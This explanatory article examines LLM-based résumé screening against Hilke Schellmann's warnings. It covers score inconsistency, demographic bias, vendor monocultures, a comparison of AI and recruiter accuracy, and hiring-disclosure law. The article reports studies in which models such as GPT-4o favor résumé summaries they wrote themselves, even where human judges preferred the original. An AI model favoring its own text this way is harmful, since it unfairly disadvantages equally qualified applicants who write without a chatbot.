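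She also cites a survey in which almost 90% of executives said they knew their tools rejected qualified candidates, and concludes that "they know this doesn't work". That conclusion goes too far, because any method of cutting a thousand applicants to fifty will reject some qualified ones, and the survey answer doesn't show whether recruiters would have rejected fewer.

Her examples of unexplained rankings come from older screening tools, many of them trained on data about past employees. Her comments on generative AI are mostly about applicants who use it and avatars that conduct interviews. Applying her warning to LLMs that rank résumés is therefore an inference, but several recent studies help test it.

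### How an LLM ranks applicants

The employer's software gives the model a job description, a résumé and an instruction. For example, *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash how likely a client was to hire a given freelancer. The model had to answer on a 10-point scale, where 2.5 means a 25% chance, and add a short explanation. An employer's software can sort applicants by such scores, or it can put several résumés into one prompt and ask the model to pick the best.

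The model writes the score as text, one small piece at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and many products then choose one partly at random. If the model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 40%, the same résumé will get a 7 about six times in ten. Vendors can reduce this randomness, but a new version of the model or a slightly different prompt can still change the score.

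The model writes its explanation in the same way. An explanation written after the score can't have caused it, and even one written before, which can influence the score, may leave out other things that mattered. The reliable way to find out whether a score depends on a detail in the résumé is to change only that detail and see whether the score changes.

### Identical CVs with different scores

Privacy International tested two products that employers can buy, Talenteria and Manatal, on free trials in January and February 2026. Talenteria uses OpenAI's models, but it isn't clear what Manatal uses. The researchers posted ten identical advertisements for a technologist and ten for a legal officer, and sent one application to each, using the same CV every time for a given role.

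Talenteria's scores for the legal officer's CV ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, two of the ten identical candidates would have failed. When the researchers set that pass mark in a later round, the product rejected only two of the technologists, both with 2.83, and kept others with the same score. That looks more like an ordinary software fault than a problem with LLMs, but it would matter just as much to an applicant.

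Manatal's scores were steadier, with eight of the ten technologists receiving 28%, but they were still hard to explain. When the researchers added a requirement for one of the United Nations' official languages, the legal officer's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Both products gave reasons for their scores, but neither showed how those reasons produced the number. One Talenteria summary listed too little experience and a lack of depth in human rights, but the score was 7 out of 10.

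The researchers also had ChatGPT write a generic CV from each job description. The technologist's version had a placeholder instead of a degree. Talenteria gave it 4.57 nearly every time, compared with at most 3.3 for the human-written CV, and Manatal gave it 55% on some attempts and 78% on others. These scores don't show that the software favours AI writing as such, because the generic CV also repeated the advertisement's vocabulary, as Schellmann has long told applicants to do.

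Ten applications per role are enough to show that identical CVs can get different scores, but too few to show how often this changes who gets an interview. Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5, changed its scoring and let recruiters override scores. It also said that employers shouldn't base decisions on its scores alone. Manatal didn't reply.

### Does the model prefer its own writing?

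A fairer test of AI writing compares two texts about the same person. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were in wide use. Nine models each rewrote the summary at the top of each résumé. Each model was shown its own summary and the original, in random order and without the rest of the résumé, and chose the one it judged stronger. The researchers tested the models directly, not hiring products.

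Self-preference here is the share of pairs in which the model picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other. After adjustment for writing features such as length and tone, the gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the five larger models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, at 82 points, which means it chose its own summary about 91 times in 100.

To check whether the models chose their own summaries simply because they were better, the researchers asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The models still tended to pick their own text where people thought the human version was better. "Self-preference" may not be quite the right name, though, because GPT-4o more often chose summaries by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 over its own. The models may partly be favoring a polished style that many LLMs share.

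The researchers then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two versions of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary written by the model that did the screening. The model shortlisted four of the ten. Candidates with the model's own summary were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with a human-written one, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

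In a real employer's pool, applicants would have different qualifications, which should matter more than the style of a summary, and few would know which model the employer used. The advantage would also shrink if everyone used a chatbot. But someone who writes a good résumé without a chatbot could lose out to an equally qualified person who uses one, and neither would know why.

Simple changes reduce the problem. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 points to 61 when it was told to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to 30 when two small models with little self-preference also voted. Much of the second improvement may come from added randomness, since replacing the small models with two coin tosses would already cut the gap to about 41.

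### Bias that averages hide

Hoffmann and colleagues tested Gemini for the kind of bias Schellmann had reported in older screeners. They built 10,800 artificial profiles of software developers, covering every combination of skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and a few other details. Each profile had a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had the model score all 172,800 pairs three times.

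Only 2.48% of the pairs got different scores on different runs, and never by more than a point, so large inconsistencies like Talenteria's are not inevitable. The model was also fairly predictable, since a simple weighted sum of the profile's features accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, and a poor match in skills lowered it by 0.7. On average, a female or Arabic-sounding name changed the score by less than 0.01.

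This qualifies her warning about opacity. Nobody can read the reasons for a score from the model's internal numbers, but a vendor, unlike an applicant, can run the model half a million times and work out much of what the score depends on.

Some differences did not show up in the average. With a perfect profile, a man with an Arabic-sounding name scored 0.026 points lower than a European man. The model deducted fewer points for his inexperience, so with too little experience he scored about 0.045 points higher. With no history on the platform, he scored about 0.09 points lower. These differences go in both directions and are tiny on a 10-point scale, so they would decide the outcome only between applicants with nearly equal scores.

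Ranking may be riskier than scoring, because demographic details counted for more when Hoffmann and her colleagues had the model compare profiles side by side. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) also examines such comparisons, where the order of the résumés can matter as well as the candidate's gender. Hoffmann and her colleagues all work for Malt, a marketplace for freelancers, and they tested only one model. They chose it partly because the marketplace they studied already uses it, but the profiles were artificial.

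The best evidence on real applicants comes from older software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games made by the company pymetrics. Its software, which was not an LLM, compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. Schellmann has tried similar games. In one, she pumped up a balloon for money and had to cash out before it burst. She doubts that this measures how someone handles risk at work.

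Across all jobs, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and about 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the software had recommended these candidates as often as those in the most favoured group.

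The study also tested what happens when many employers buy software from the same vendor. On average, the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If each decision were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four. According to Stanford HAI, the actual figure was 10%. Even among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation.

Some clustering is expected, since a weak candidate will do badly with any competent screener. The researchers note that they found no such clustering in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to large American companies. But those applicants were fictitious and had broadly comparable résumés, so the same ones were less likely to keep failing. The researchers' simulation of how each applicant would have done at every job is more telling. Everyone would have got at least one recommendation,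 but applicants would have needed to send about 25 applications, instead of 10 if decisions were independent, for fewer than one in a thousand to get no recommendations.

This gives applicants another reason to apply everywhere, which is what overwhelmed recruiters in the first place. LLMs could make the problem worse if competing vendors build their products on the same few models, though nobody has yet measured this effect with real applicants.

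### When software does better than recruiters

A fair test of Schellmann's warning has to compare the software's rankings with decisions recruiters make without it. Recruiters can explain their decisions, but their explanations can be wrong too. Schellmann acknowledges this when she warns that interviewers confuse confidence with competence.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human and AI scoring of job interviews in a field experiment. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States in spring 2024 and got 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

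The recruiters' scores changed with the time of day. A good or bad first answer also affected how they judged the later ones, and they gave many applicants similar marks. These problems were weaker or absent in the AI tool's scoring. The share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

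These results count against any general claim that opaque software chooses badly. They are also close to the long-term comparison that Schellmann has asked for. The large gap is that a career on LinkedIn shows whether employers wanted someone, but not how well that person did the work. Most Fortune 100 companies used the researchers' partner platform, so the AI score might predict later jobs partly because other employers screen with the same tool.

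One-way recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, while live online interviews cut it by 20%. Some of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 points less likely than men to finish. Even if a tool judges the remaining applicants better than a recruiter would, the employer can still be left with a worse choice.

Schellmann agrees that better tools are possible. On TED Radio Hour, she imagines AI that tells a manager after an interview to stop chatting about high school and stick to the structured questions. On Leading People, she says the best predictor of performance is a trial of the work itself, and suggests simulating parts of a job in virtual reality. She estimates that personality explains perhaps 10% of performance "on a good day". She expects good job-specific tests to be expensive, because someone has to work out what each job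 requires, and she isn't sure companies will bother.

### Her remedies

Schellmann wants vendors to publish the technical reports on how they built and tested their tools. Some of the few she has seen relied on small groups of college students in their twenties, which is weak evidence of how the tools work for a 50-year-old without a degree. She also wants employers to run pilots and try to trick the software before they buy it, and to speak publicly when a pilot fails. They keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, so the next company believes the marketing.

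Schellmann doesn't trust vendors to check themselves. One vendor paid a computer scientist to test its game. He told her that the game looked fair when he compared women with men, or one racial group with another, but fell below the four-fifths threshold when he compared Black women with groups of men. He said the company pressured him to leave this out of the final report. In *Rethinking the hiring process in the AI era with Hilke Schellmann* (Weaver, 2024), she proposes that nonprofit groups test the tools, and that people build tools for the public good and put them in the public domain.

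The pymetrics study is good evidence for independent testing. The company's own researchers had pooled all the jobs and found no problem, while outside researchers with the same kind of data found one by looking at each job separately. The outside researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no power to edit or veto their work. But the results came out more than three years after the last application in the data. Talenteria says it releases a new version about once a month, so a single technical report or audit would soon be out of date. LLM screeners probably need a standard set of test résumés that someone reruns after every update.

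### What employers have to disclose

In December 2024, Schellmann told Welcome to the Jungle that she had "not heard of a country" that makes companies tell the public or a government agency when they use these tools. She was roughly right about public disclosure by employers, but some applicants already had a right to information. Privacy International notes that data-protection law in the EU and the UK lets people request their data and meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The law also restricts significant decisions made by software alone.

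Schellmann describes a web programmer living in Spain who used such a law. He applied for a job in the UK, had to play a game like Tetris, and was rejected almost immediately, on a British bank holiday. He demanded his data under UK law and received a lot of material on how the company had assessed him. The case ended in a settlement. She calls people like him "one in a million" because an applicant has to both suspect the software and know the law.

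New York City, though not a country, had gone further than her remark suggests. Since July 2023, employers there who rely heavily on an automated hiring tool have had to get a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants in advance. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans most emotion recognition at work and treats hiring software as high-risk. It also requires employers to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. That duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until as late as December 2027. Schellmann welcomed the Act's attention to hiring but noted that nobody had settled how to check whether an algorithm is fair.

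In the United States, applicants mostly have to go to court to challenge automated screening. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed people aged 40 and over to bring a collective age-discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. Schellmann says such cases are hard to start because applicants must show wrongdoing, and a rejection alone doesn't prove it.

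Even a successful claim may not produce an explanation. Lizzie, a makeup artist at a British department store, lost her job during the pandemic after her employer made her take a one-way video interview on HireVue. She and two colleagues sued and reached a settlement. Lizzie learned that her score had been in the lowest band, between 0 and 33, but never found out whether a technical error had caused it.
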